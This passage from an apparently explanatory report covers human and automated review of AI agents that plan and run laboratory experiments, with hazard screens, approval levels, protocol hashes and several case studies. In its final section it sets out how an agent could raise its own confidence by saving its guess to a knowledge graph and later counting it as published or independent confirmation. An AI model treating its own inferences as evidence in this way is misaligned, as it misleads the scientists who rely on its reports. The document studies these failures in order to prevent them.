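| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flags, or 16%, are correct. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each flag will work for about 39 hours and find about five false alarms for every real danger. After the first few dozen, the reviewer might well start approving flagged plans without checking them properly. The screen is still useful, since only 0.2% of the plans it doesn't flag are dangerous, compared with 2% of all plans. But two of the 884 plans it passed are dangerous, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest.

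A test of only high-risk tasks can't show any of this. The same screen would score 90% on it, and a screen that flagged everything would score 100%. To estimate the false alarm rate, a laboratory can run the screen on a few hundred of its past plans that experts approved and that caused no trouble.

A second screen can reduce either kind of error but not both. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first screen's, the expected results are:

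| Rule | Dangerous plans missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One screen | 2 | 98 |
| Stop if either screen flags the plan | 0.2 | 186 |
| Stop only if both flag it | 3.8 | 10 |

Two LLMs are unlikely to make independent errors. In the ChemTriage study, the full system and GPT-5.6 Sol alone were both wrong on 19 plans and gave the same wrong answer on 18 of them. Some overlap was inevitable because the full system contains Sol. Still, it is better to pair an LLM with a different type of check, such as a table of incompatible chemicals, than with another LLM.

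People make different mistakes from AI systems, and *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that tests of AI on its own miss this. A person may overlook a hazard because of tiredness or inattention, so a consistent AI check can add a margin of safety even if it is far from perfect. This is a good argument for adding an AI screen to human review, but it depends on the two making errors independently. If reviewers stop looking for hazards because the software has already looked, the margin disappears.

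It also helps to make false alarms quick to resolve. A reviewer who is told only "Possible chemical hazard" has to recheck the whole plan. A specific question, such as "Orbic acid and bleach release chlorine, so which disinfectant will you use in step 9?", takes a minute to answer. Such questions suit accidents, but if the agent suspects misuse, it should hold the plan and leave the decision to the person responsible for expert sign-off, because the user's answer may not be reliable.

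### Rules that apply whoever wrote the plan

A laboratory keeps all its existing legal duties when it uses AI. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's laboratory standard, 29 CFR 1910.1450, requires employers to keep a written plan for protecting staff from hazardous chemicals. The written plan must state which procedures need the employer's approval before anyone starts them. If an agent's plan includes one of these procedures, the approval is still necessary, even if every automatic check has passed. Sun and colleagues based the safety criteria for their robot tasks on the same standard. In Britain, employers must assess the risks before work with hazardous substances begins.

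Biological work needs a separate review. American institutions that receive National Institutes of Health funding for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA need a biosafety committee, which reviews the organism, the genetic change and the level of containment. If the agent later replaces a harmless strain with one from a patient, the committee's decision may no longer cover the experiment. The software should treat any change of strain, gene or room as a new plan.

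Before shipping, many companies that make DNA to order compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins and check who the customer is. This screening provides protection against misuse that the laboratory's own software can't, because it applies to the physical material and doesn't depend on what the agent or its user wrote. It doesn't address hazards that involve no ordered DNA. Wintermute and colleagues describe a model's refusals, DNA screening and biosafety oversight as separate layers that can't replace one another.

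A 2024 US federal framework required researchers with government funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 an executive order called for revising or replacing that framework and the 2024 policy on dual-use research. A laboratory therefore shouldn't assume that the 2024 versions still apply, or write them permanently into an agent's instructions. Its biosafety officer should confirm the current requirements when the plan comes up for approval, and again before anyone orders the DNA. The agent should not be able to place the order.

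## Expert review before anything is run

Once a plan has passed the automatic checks, a qualified person decides whether it may run. This approval, called expert sign-off, answers four separate questions:

| Question | Who can usually answer it | Example from the orbic acid plan |
|---|---|---|
| Is the hypothesis likely enough to be worth testing? | A specialist in the subject | Can the acid get into living cells? |
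| Would the experiment be informative? | Someone who has run similar experiments, or a statistician | Are 25 pieces of tubing per group enough? |
| Is the plan safe? | A safety officer and the technician who will carry it out | What will the acid touch during cleaning? |
| Is the plan permitted? | The institution's biosafety or ethics committee | Does the existing approval cover this strain? |

A hypothesis can pass the first question without being probable. A one-in-ten chance of success may justify a week's work with cheap tubing, but not a year's work with patients' samples.

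One experienced scientist can sometimes answer all four questions for a routine plan. With an unfamiliar plan, the microbiologist may not know how the robot handles waste, and the safety officer may not know whether the enzyme matters. A scientist who is excited about an idea also has a reason to play down its hazards. Any one reviewer should therefore be able to stop the plan. If the laboratory averaged their scores instead, a plan with 5 out of 5 on three questions and 1 on safety would still get a high score of 4.

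### How well experts judge AI-generated ideas

*Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) describes SciMuse, which suggests joint projects for pairs of researchers. Its knowledge graph contains 123,128 concepts and more than 168 million links from over 58 million papers. A link means only that two concepts appeared in the same title or abstract, so the graph has no named relations such as "inhibits".

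Gu and Krenn invited 267 research group leaders from Germany's Max Planck Society, and 110 took part. Each leader received 48 ideas that GPT-4 had written from recent paper titles by the leader and a possible collaborator. For two-thirds of the ideas, GPT-4 also received a pair of concepts from the graph. The leaders rated how interesting the ideas were, from 1 to 5, and returned 4,451 ratings:

| What GPT-4 received | Mean rating | Ideas rated 4 or 5 (%) |
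|---|---|---|
| Titles and a concept pair predicted to attract many citations | 2.35 | 23.3 |
| Titles and a random concept pair | 2.45 | 25.2 |
| Titles only | 2.41 | 26.2 |

The most common rating was 1, and the concept pairs from the graph did not make the ideas more interesting. A path of named relations might help more than a bare pair, but this study didn't test one. The low ratings don't show that people would have done better. In a small follow-up, six group leaders gave PhD students' ideas an average rating of 2.47, compared with 2.50 for GPT-4's ideas and 2.58 for those of the newer GPT-5.2. The students had only ten minutes per idea and no internet access, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

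Ratings fell as the distance between the two researchers' fields grew. The leaders may have disliked interdisciplinary ideas or preferred ideas close to their own work. Either would be a problem for an agent that looks for links between distant fields, because a reviewer from one field could undervalue its most original proposals. It would be sensible to have a specialist from each end of the path review such a proposal.

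An interesting idea can still be false, and Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents built on the LLM Gemini, provides some evidence from the laboratory. It searches the web for material instead of using a knowledge graph, and its "proximity graph" only groups similar hypotheses. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), biomedical experts compared its answers to 11 research problems with those of three other AI models. They gave Co-Scientist 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Its average rank was the best of the four, but it was 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4, where random ranking would give 2.5. With only 11 problems, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

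The researchers then looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of the system's 30 top-ranked candidates, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. In a second round, the system had to propose drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect, halving the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar. Halving the growth of non-leukaemia cells took 180 nanomolar. Two other types of leukaemia cell required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to affect them would also harm the non-leukaemia cells.

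These results don't show how much the oncologists' judgement helped, because the researchers tested only the drugs that the oncologists chose. The other 25 might have done just as well. A laboratory can measure its reviewers' judgement by also running a few randomly chosen plans that they considered safe but unpromising. If those plans succeed as often as the plans they preferred, the reviewers are still useful for safety, but their opinions about which hypotheses are true add little.

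Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared ratings of ideas before and after researchers had carried them out. The ideas concerned natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of them and human experts the other 19. The study describes no knowledge graph. Si and colleagues randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the results from 1 to 10:

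| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure at first, but lower in the end. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' did, though the final difference was not statistically significant when each project counted once. For most measures, an idea's first score was only weakly related to its final one. The reviewers were not good at predicting from a written proposal how well an experiment would work. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may write more realistic proposals, but reviewers would still face this difficulty.

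A reviewer can reduce this problem by approving a small pilot first. For orbic acid, the pilot could be a two-day test of whether the acid lowers signal S in living bacteria. The full experiment on tubing would follow only if it does.

### What an expert missed in AutoLabs

Experts are also supposed to catch mistakes in the procedure. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues studied this in *AutoLabs* (2026) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The AutoLabs system, which doesn't use a knowledge graph, turns a description of a chemistry experiment into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that measures and mixes chemicals in small vials. A supervising agent passes the work to five others, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange the vials, plan steps such as heating, and write the final list of steps. Another agent then checks the list, and ordinary software converts it into a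 file for the robot.

The researchers first ran 20 versions of the system without human help, ten times each on five experiments. Whenever an agent asked a question, it received the same reply, "Please use your best judgment and proceed". The researchers compared the resulting protocols with correct ones written by hand. Versions whose agents all used the reasoning model o3-mini calculated chemical amounts far more accurately than versions that used GPT-4o. The version that calculated amounts most accurately had a typical error of about 3% of the range of correct values.

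They then tested the system with two kinds of user. Three data scientists and software engineers with little knowledge of chemistry answered the agents' questions but were told not to volunteer corrections. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, the protocols from these sessions were less accurate than those from the fully automatic runs. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that unclear answers misled the agents and that the agents would have done better using their own judgement.

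The expert was a systems engineer who knew the robot well and had instructions to correct any mistakes. The protocols improved on most of the experiments, but some errors remained:

| Experiment | What the expert noticed | What the expert missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Eight calibration samples | No problems | None reported |
| 2. Battery electrolytes | One salt added in several steps, which the system failed to combine | None reported |
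| 3. Synthesis on one plate | Densities left out of the calculations | Missing stirring speeds |
| 4. Synthesis on two plates | A solid not added first | Caps and stirring speeds not assigned to the correct plates |
| 5. Synthesis with timed samples | A delay that made the timers useless | A stirring speed of zero and an unnecessary delay |

The expert caught errors in the chemistry but missed routine details, perhaps because a reviewer concentrating on the chemicals can easily overlook a missing cap. Such an omission could still ruin an experiment if the solvent evaporates or the mixture separates.

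The study was small, and Panapitiya and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from one expert. Only the expert was allowed to correct the system, so some of the difference between expert and non-expert results may come from their different instructions rather than expertise. The robot physically carried out only the first two experiments, so the study doesn't show how much the missed errors would have mattered.

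This suggests that the expert should concentrate on the chemistry and the purpose of the experiment, while software checks that every plate has a cap, a stirring speed and a final temperature. AutoLabs already had seven specific checks for things like units, delays and plate sizes, but none specifically for missing caps or stirring speeds. According to *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), the team is developing more checks. Clear instructions also help. Without human help, the system left out a necessary cooling step about half the time, but almost never when the description mentioned the step.

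The engineer had helped write the protocols, so the review was not independent. Sign-off should come from someone who did not work on the plan with the agent and can read it without already knowing what was intended.

### Why reviewers trust automated advice too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes if doing so took extra effort or they had a favourable view of AI.

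*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system did not point out. The second error is probably the greater danger in plan review. If the hazard screen gives no warning about bleach, the safety officer may not check for that hazard. Frequent false alarms can have the opposite effect and lead people to ignore the system altogether.

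*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology. People with less confidence in their ability also tend to seek more advice. A microbiologist reviewing an unfamiliar chemical step might therefore depend on the agent where it most needs checking.

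The problem may be smaller for real experts than these findings suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. Experts doing tasks from their own work showed much weaker bias or none. A scientist whose laboratory will suffer if the plan fails has a good reason to read it carefully, though that care may fade after reviewing dozens of plans.

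*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that over-reliance is usually unintentional. Reminding reviewers to be careful is therefore unlikely to be enough, and changing how they receive and judge the plan is more promising.

**Showing sources and contrary evidence.** An explanation can make over-reliance worse, because a fluent argument is persuasive whether or not it is correct. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations help when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. The reviewer should therefore see the original passage for each link, with the strongest contrary result next to it. For orbic acid, the reviewer would see three short passages and Laboratory 2's finding that signal S had no effect on catheter tubing. An agent's summary of the same material would take just as long to read and be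 harder to check.

People rely less on an AI system if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. A reviewer has to see the plan, but the software can hide the agent's confidence, hazard rating and arguments until the reviewer has read the hypothesis and steps, estimated the chance of success, and listed the hazards. If the reviewer lists a hazard that the agent didn't, such as chlorine, they have found a gap in the hazard screen. Reviewing plans this way takes extra time, so a laboratory may want to reserve it for plans that could injure someone.

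**Planting known errors.** Deliberately planted errors can test human reviewers as well as AI validators. Airports test their staff similarly, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. Suppose a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80%, and also finds 12 real ones. If the real errors are equally hard to find, there were probably about 15 of them (12/0.8), and the reviewer missed about three. With only 20 planted errors, the reviewer's true detection rate could be from about 56% to 94%, so the estimate of 15 is rough.

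The studies of automation bias described here don't test planted errors in research plans, so it is uncertain how planting errors affects reviewers' attention. Planted errors do at least give the laboratory a measurement it would otherwise lack. They should include dull errors, such as a missing cap, as well as dramatic ones. The software must block every altered plan from reaching the robot, even if a reviewer approves it.

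### Does a person have to approve every plan?

Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risks of AI scientists* that developers "must prioritize risk control over autonomous capabilities". Their main reason is that an action can be harmless in one context and dangerous in another. A synthesis can follow all the correct steps and still release a toxic gas, a danger that an experienced chemist might foresee but an agent might miss. Because experiments act on the physical world, an error can injure someone before anyone can correct it.

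The article proposes that agents start with well-understood, low-risk tasks and gain more freedom as they meet safety targets. An expert would have to approve any action for which the agent has too little supporting data. The article also suggests that a committee of experts could approve each request to use especially dangerous tools. It acknowledges that more thorough checks make the system slower. It is a proposal and gives no figures for how many accidents such a system would prevent.

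The Chalmers group had a person assess the safety of each yeast plan, but thinks software could in principle do this. The best argument for this is that many laboratories repeat a few types of experiment. If every plan adds one of 50 approved substances to the same harmless yeast, experts can set a maximum dose for each substance and decide in advance which of the 1,225 possible pairs are safe to combine. Software can then apply those decisions to every plan without errors from fatigue. The AutoLabs expert's mistakes support this argument, since a simple program could have found a missing stirring speed.

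The argument is much weaker for unfamiliar plans. Even the best system in the ChemTriage tests approved some plans that it should have stopped. LLM reviewers may also have different priorities from people. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research finding that LLM reviews of papers focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. That weakness matters more for choosing hypotheses than for finding hazards.

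Others object that constant approval removes the reason for using an agent. Suppose an agent can run 24 one-hour experiments in a day. If each result has to wait half an hour for a reviewer who works eight hours a day, the laboratory will complete about five. For the catheter experiment, which takes two days, the same half-hour adds only 1% to the total time. Review therefore slows short experiments much more than long ones, and the objection is strongest for fast closed loops.

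*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) offers a good alternative for such loops. An expert approves a set of limits, and the agent then works within them without further approval. The limits cover the goal, the measurement method, the number and size of the injections, and which samples the agent may use. The expert can stop the agent at any time, and the agent can't send commands directly to the instrument.

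The team tested this at the University of Toronto on 28 small reactions for making a dye. The agent chose the order in which an instrument measured the samples, interpreted the results, and repeated measurements that looked wrong. At one point it worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results. In a separate simulation with the same data, the agent found the best reaction in about seven measurements, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

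The trial also showed that approved limits could be changed outside the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher wanted to measure every sample and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the database. The change was harmless, but someone could have altered a dose or a temperature the same way.

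The trial was also relatively safe. Chemists had reviewed the list of reactions, and the samples were ready before the agent began choosing which to measure. A bad choice would mainly have wasted instrument time. The result supports a single approval for this kind of work, but it provides little evidence about an agent that chooses which chemicals to mix.

Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by giving the same plans, some with planted hazards, to human reviewers, to software, and to software followed by a human. They would count the missed hazards, false alarms and hours spent. Ordinary laboratory records can't provide this evidence quickly. As in an audit of links, showing with 95% confidence that a reviewer misses fewer than 1% of dangerous plans takes about 300 such plans with no misses. If 2% of real plans are dangerous, the laboratory would have to wait for about 15,000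 plans to get 300 dangerous ones.

The most useful figure would be the number of hazards that people catch after the software has finished. Having people approve every plan for a certain type of experiment is worth the delay if they keep finding serious hazards, but a waste of their time if they find almost none. Until such results exist, laboratories can reasonably base the amount of review on how much harm a mistake could do. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* similarly recommends that laboratories decide which tasks they should not automate, and expects some resistance because of the lost efficiency.

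### Three levels of approval

The following scheme combines the gradual approach of Tang and colleagues with the fixed limits of Liu and colleagues. The reviewer first asks what the worst realistic outcome would be if one precaution failed, and then whether anyone could undo it:

| Worst realistic outcome | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Lost time or materials | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Minor injury or damaged equipment | Level 2 | Level 3 |
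| Serious injury, or harm outside the laboratory | Level 3 | Level 3 |

Reversibility matters even when nobody gets hurt. A technician can replace a spoiled sample of ordinary broth, but nobody can replace the last sample from a patient with a rare infection, so a plan that would use it up belongs in Level 2. A minor injury can also have a permanent effect, such as a lasting allergy to a chemical.

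| Level | Who approves | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One specialist and the safety officer approve the limits once | Run any plan within the limits, for up to 50 runs or 30 days | Choose which pieces of tubing to measure next |
| 2 | One specialist and the safety officer approve each plan | Run the approved version only | Test orbic acid on a harmless strain |
| 3 | Two specialists, the safety officer and any committee the rules require | Prepare the plan, while a person starts each hazardous step | Repeat the test with a strain from an infected patient |

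The numbers in Level 1 are starting points. A laboratory with few problems could raise them, and one that keeps finding errors should lower them. An expiry date is necessary because many small runs, each harmless, can add up to a dangerous amount of waste or an unintended result.

The scheme needs a few fixed rules:

- The agent may suggest a level, but only the safety officer can set it.
- If nobody knows the worst outcome, or anyone suspects misuse, the plan goes to Level 3.
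- Any change to a plan or its limits goes back through the hazard screen and the same approvals. The software should make this easy, so that nobody has a reason to edit the database.
- Legal requirements apply at every level. Level 1 doesn't replace a permit.
- Anyone in the laboratory may stop a run, but only the people who approved it may restart it.

### A completed review sheet

This sheet covers the first version of the orbic acid plan. Both reviewers wrote down their own estimates and concerns before they saw the agent's.

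| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan | Orbic acid on silicone catheter tubing, version 1 |
| Claim | At 200 micromolar, the acid lowers signal S and reduces film weight by at least 20% |
| Chance of success | Microbiologist: 25%. Agent: 70% |
| Evidence for | Papers 1, 2 and 3. The microbiologist read all three passages and found no retractions |
| Evidence against | Paper 10 found no effect of signal S on catheter tubing. Paper 1 used purified enzyme, so the acid may not enter living cells |
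| Likely enough to test? | **Yes.** The materials are cheap, and the result would help to resolve the conflict between Papers 3 and 10 |
| Informative? | **Not yet.** The plan adds signal S to bacteria treated with the acid, but not to untreated bacteria. Without that group, a thicker film might only show that extra signal thickens any film |
| Safe? | **No.** Step 9 puts acid-treated tubing in bleach, which releases chlorine. Alcohol is not a suitable substitute because the tubing then goes into a hot drying oven. Use the steam steriliser |
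| Permitted? | **Yes.** The laboratory's current approval covers this harmless strain in this room |
| Worst realistic outcome | Version 1: irritated airways from chlorine. With steam: a minor burn. Both are reversible |
| Approval level | Level 2 |
| Limits | This strain only, no more than 600 micromolar of acid, 9 groups of 25 pieces of tubing, no bleach or alcohol |
| Stop and ask if | The bacteria fail to grow in the untreated group, a stock solution runs out, or anyone wants to change the strain |
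| Decision | **Return for changes.** Add the missing group, replace step 9, and repeat the hazard screen. Both reviewers must approve version 2 before it runs |
| Time spent | Microbiologist: 50 minutes. Safety officer: 20 minutes |
| Signed | Microbiologist and safety officer, with the date |

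## Running the experiment and recording the result

Suppose both reviewers approve version 2 of the orbic acid plan, which adds the missing group and replaces the bleach with steam. Their approval does little good if the robot runs something else. King points out that mistakes matter more once an LLM controls laboratory machines, because a wrong instruction can break the machines, use up materials that are hard to replace or put people in danger.

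### Keeping the run within the approved plan

The robot should run only the file that the reviewers approved. Software can enforce this with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, so the software can refuse any file whose hash differs from the approved one. If the steam steriliser breaks down and a technician changes the plan back to bleach, the edited plan gets a new hash and has to go through the hazard screen and both reviewers again.

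Reviewers can approve predictable changes in advance, such as repeating a failed measurement up to two times. Otherwise every minor problem stops the run, and people look for ways around the check.

Instruments also need limits that the agent can't change. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran experiments on two automated platforms. One, RoboChem-Flex, pumps chemicals through a small reactor under a lamp. A separate program on the robot's computer accepts only one series of experiments at a time, checks each request against what the equipment can do, and rejects requests that conflict with the robot's current state. A technician must also log in locally and certify the layout of the vials before any chemistry begins. For the catheter experiment, a similar program could reject any dose above the approved 600 micromolar.

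The technician's check is necessary because software usually records only where each bottle should be. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) explains that liquid-handling robots rely on the user to confirm the set-up, and that a plate in the wrong slot or a missing reservoir can cause a collision or a wrong transfer. If someone swaps the orbic acid with the control acid, the robot will follow the approved protocol exactly and produce a misleading result. Scanning barcodes on the bottles would catch many such mistakes.

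A person must be able to stop the run without relying on the agent. A software pause may be too slow for an emergency. When Setty and colleagues paused a pipetting robot automatically, it took about 13 seconds to halt because it stopped only at the next break between steps. That is fast enough to save some samples but not to protect someone's hand, so the robot also needs an emergency button that works directly on the hardware. The plan should specify what happens to heaters and cooling pumps after a stop, since switching off the cooling could be more dangerous than letting the run continue.

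### Faults during a run

The easiest faults to handle are those that stop the robot. The A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, halts when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. It then alerts a graduate student, who can check the cameras and try to fix the problem from bed (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*).

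Other faults produce no error message. A simple pipetting robot that has lost its tip makes the same movements as before and logs a normal transfer. *BioMARS* (2025) lists such faults in automated cell culture, including missing tips, tips that fall off while drawing up liquid, and a reagent bottle with its lid still on. *LabRobFail* (2026) sorts the failures of chemistry robots into 11 types. In one example, a robot holds a glass rod at the wrong angle and can't insert it properly into a beaker, so the mixture isn't stirred enough.

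Liquid handlers that cost $100,000 to $300,000 can detect many pipetting faults by measuring pressure. Setty and colleagues tried to detect faults in a cheaper robot with a webcam, and planted each fault five times. The system caught a missing tip every time. When the robot dispensed too little liquid, the system caught three of five cases with red dye, three of five with yellow and none with water. When a vision-language model (an LLM that also reads images) checked every well, the system caught all five cases with each dye but only one of five with water, and the projected cost rose from $1.63 to $10.33 per plate. Many laboratory solutions are as clear as water, so a laboratory with such a camera needs another check, such as weighing the plate before and after dispensing.

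A yield figure alone doesn't show whether the reaction or the measurement failed. The first RoboChem-Flex experiment returned a yield of exactly zero, and the software marked the analysis as valid. The operator asked the agent to investigate. It examined the raw spectrum, found no real peak where the product should appear, and confirmed that the instrument had made the intended measurement, so the zero yield was correct.

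Möller and colleagues also configured the system to halt after five such results in a row, which would suggest a broken instrument. The right threshold depends on how common real zeros are. The agent's campaign had two zeros in 23 experiments, but an earlier human-directed campaign had 27 in 50. At that rate, five independent experiments have about a 5% chance of all being real zeros (0.54⁵), so the rule would sometimes stop a working instrument.

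Agents can also choose experiments for bad reasons without any visible fault. Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, compared an LLM with human experts in a search for catalysts. According to Möller and colleagues, the LLM focused on a narrow group of recipes and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught.

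### The A-Lab's disputed materials

A run can go as planned and still put a false claim into the literature. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) originally reported that the A-Lab's robots had made 41 new materials from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. The team has since corrected the paper, which now gives lower figures.

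The robots mixed and heated powders, then measured the products by X-ray diffraction. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on how their atoms are arranged, so each material produces a pattern of peaks. Software interpreted the pattern in two stages:

1. A neural network compared it with simulated patterns of known compounds and the target. The software ran 100 versions of the network, each with a random half of its connections removed, and used the share that agreed as the confidence score.
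2. A second program adjusted a model of the suspected compounds until the calculated pattern fitted the measured one as closely as possible. Chemists call this Rietveld refinement.

A run counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the product.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the results and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Of 36 materials that the original paper classed as full successes, they found problems with 35, and some had more than one:

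| Problem | Materials affected |
|---|---|
| The model fitted the measured pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound was already in a standard database | 3 |

The most common problem concerns the positions of the atoms. In the predicted structure of one magnesium nickel oxide, each metal has its own positions in the crystal, but in the known material the two metals share positions at random. The ordered structure should produce an extra X-ray diffraction peak at about 21 degrees. The A-Lab's pattern had no such peak, so the robots had probably made the known material. In another case, the predicted compound and a known compound related to the pigment Naples yellow have almost identical patterns, so X-ray diffraction can hardly distinguish them.

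Leeman and colleagues argue that a laboratory should not look only for evidence of the target. Before claiming a new material, it should also test whether known materials that could form from the same ingredients explain the pattern equally well. Agreement among the 100 versions of the network doesn't replace this test, because they were all trained on the same patterns.

The critics had to reconstruct the data from published graphs and did not claim that their fits were definitive. The A-Lab's team later re-analysed the patterns by hand. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report in *Author Correction* that this confirmed 36 of 40 successes (not the same 36 that the critics examined) and left four inconclusive. They say that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also remove a compound that was in the training data by mistake, and now claim success on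 36 of 57 targets.

The two sides still use different standards. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while the critics asked whether the robots had made a material that nobody had made before. The critics were largely right on that question, and the corrected paper acknowledges that, for many of the targets, the same or closely related compositions had been reported earlier.

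### Storing observations apart from conclusions

The A-Lab's X-ray patterns are as useful now as they were in 2023, although the claims based on them have changed. A knowledge graph should therefore store an observation and the conclusion drawn from it as separate nodes, so that a curator can replace the conclusion and keep the data. An invented result for orbic acid might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
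|---|---|
| Observation 1 | At 200 micromolar, the film weighed 31% less than untreated film |
| Observation 2 | Signal S did not measurably change |
| Conclusion | Orbic acid thins the film, but probably not by reducing signal S |
| Hypothesis | Inconclusive under the rules set before the run |
| Protocol | Version 2, with its hash. No changes during the run |
| Raw data | Every film weight, signal reading and instrument file |
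| Quality checks | The protective coating prevented film, and the control acid had no effect |
| Failures | The gripper dropped two of the 225 pieces of tubing |
| Who drew the conclusion | The agent. The microbiologist agreed |

If the agent stored only "orbic acid *reduces* film formation", the next agent to search the graph might take the original three-link path as confirmed, even though the second observation suggests that the path is not the explanation.

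Zitnik (2026) similarly proposes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that AI should maintain a record linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it. The record's format also has to stay stable. Reder and colleagues warn from their work on the Chalmers database that a change too small for a person to notice can stop an agent from reading the data.

The system must also match each result to the right sample. RAISE, the second platform in the Óptima study, mixes liquids and measures the shape of a droplet. Its messages have no identification numbers, so the software runs one experiment at a time and checks that the recipe returned with each result matches the one it sent.

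### Failed measurements and negative results

A negative result means that the laboratory looked for an effect and didn't find one, while a failed measurement provides no information about the effect. The Óptima agent's first program for RAISE confused the two, which harmed the experiments that followed.

The agent was looking for a mixture of ethanol and detergent that would form a droplet whose edge met the surface at 65 degrees, known as the contact angle. The program recorded every failure as 180 degrees, an extremely poor result. The first failure was a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the equipment couldn't prepare. The optimiser, a statistical program that chooses the next experiment from earlier results, treated the 180-degree result as evidence against ethanol, and its next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol.

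Two later failures came from mixtures with 30% to 36% ethanol, close to the best results so far. A researcher found that a backlight had moved slightly, so the software could not detect the droplet's outline. Nobody told the agent, so the program again recorded 180 degrees and steered the search away from a promising region.

When the agent reviewed the results, it recognised that a failed measurement should count as missing data. With the operator's approval, it started a new campaign with the 18 valid observations, so the laboratory didn't have to repeat any experiments. The new program would retry a failed measurement up to twice and then leave the value blank. The best angle reached 67.8 degrees, short of the target, and the agent advised changing the ingredients.

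Real negative results can save a lot of work. The A-Lab stores the reactions it observes between pairs of substances, and had identified 88 by the end of the 17 days. Suppose powders A and B first form substance X, and further heating doesn't turn X into the target. If powders C and D also form X at a low temperature, the A-Lab doesn't need to heat them further, because heating X has already failed to produce the target. Szymanski and colleagues report that this can reduce the number of recipes to test by up to 80%.

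A negative result helps an agent avoid repeating tests only if the record includes the experimental conditions. If orbic acid has no effect on one strain at 200 micromolar, the agent can skip the same test, but it shouldn't rule out testing a higher dose or a different bacterium. If the positive control also failed, the agent shouldn't use the result to rule out any experiment.

Stored results are also useless if the agent ignores them. Gupta, Hartford and Liu, in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, randomly shuffled the experimental outcomes they gave to LLM agents, and the agents did just as well as they did with the true outcomes. The agents were evidently choosing experiments based on what they had learned in training. The study used open-source models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. A laboratory can easily run the same test on its own agent.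 Möller and colleagues reduce the problem by letting a statistical optimiser choose most of the experiments.

### How an agent's guess becomes evidence

An agent that writes to its own graph can become more confident without any new data. Suppose it starts by giving orbic acid a 25% chance of reducing film on catheters, which is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that it multiplies the odds by 4 for every finding that seems to support the idea:

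| Step | What happens | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent infers from Papers 1, 2 and 3 that the acid may reduce film. It saves "orbic acid *reduces* film" as an ordinary link | 25% |
| 2 | A week later, it searches for evidence, retrieves this link and treats it as a published finding | 57% |
| 3 | It writes a summary that describes the effect as established. Extraction software turns the summary into another link, which the agent also retrieves | 84% |
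| 4 | A second agent reads both links and saves the same conclusion. The first agent counts this as independent confirmation | 96% |

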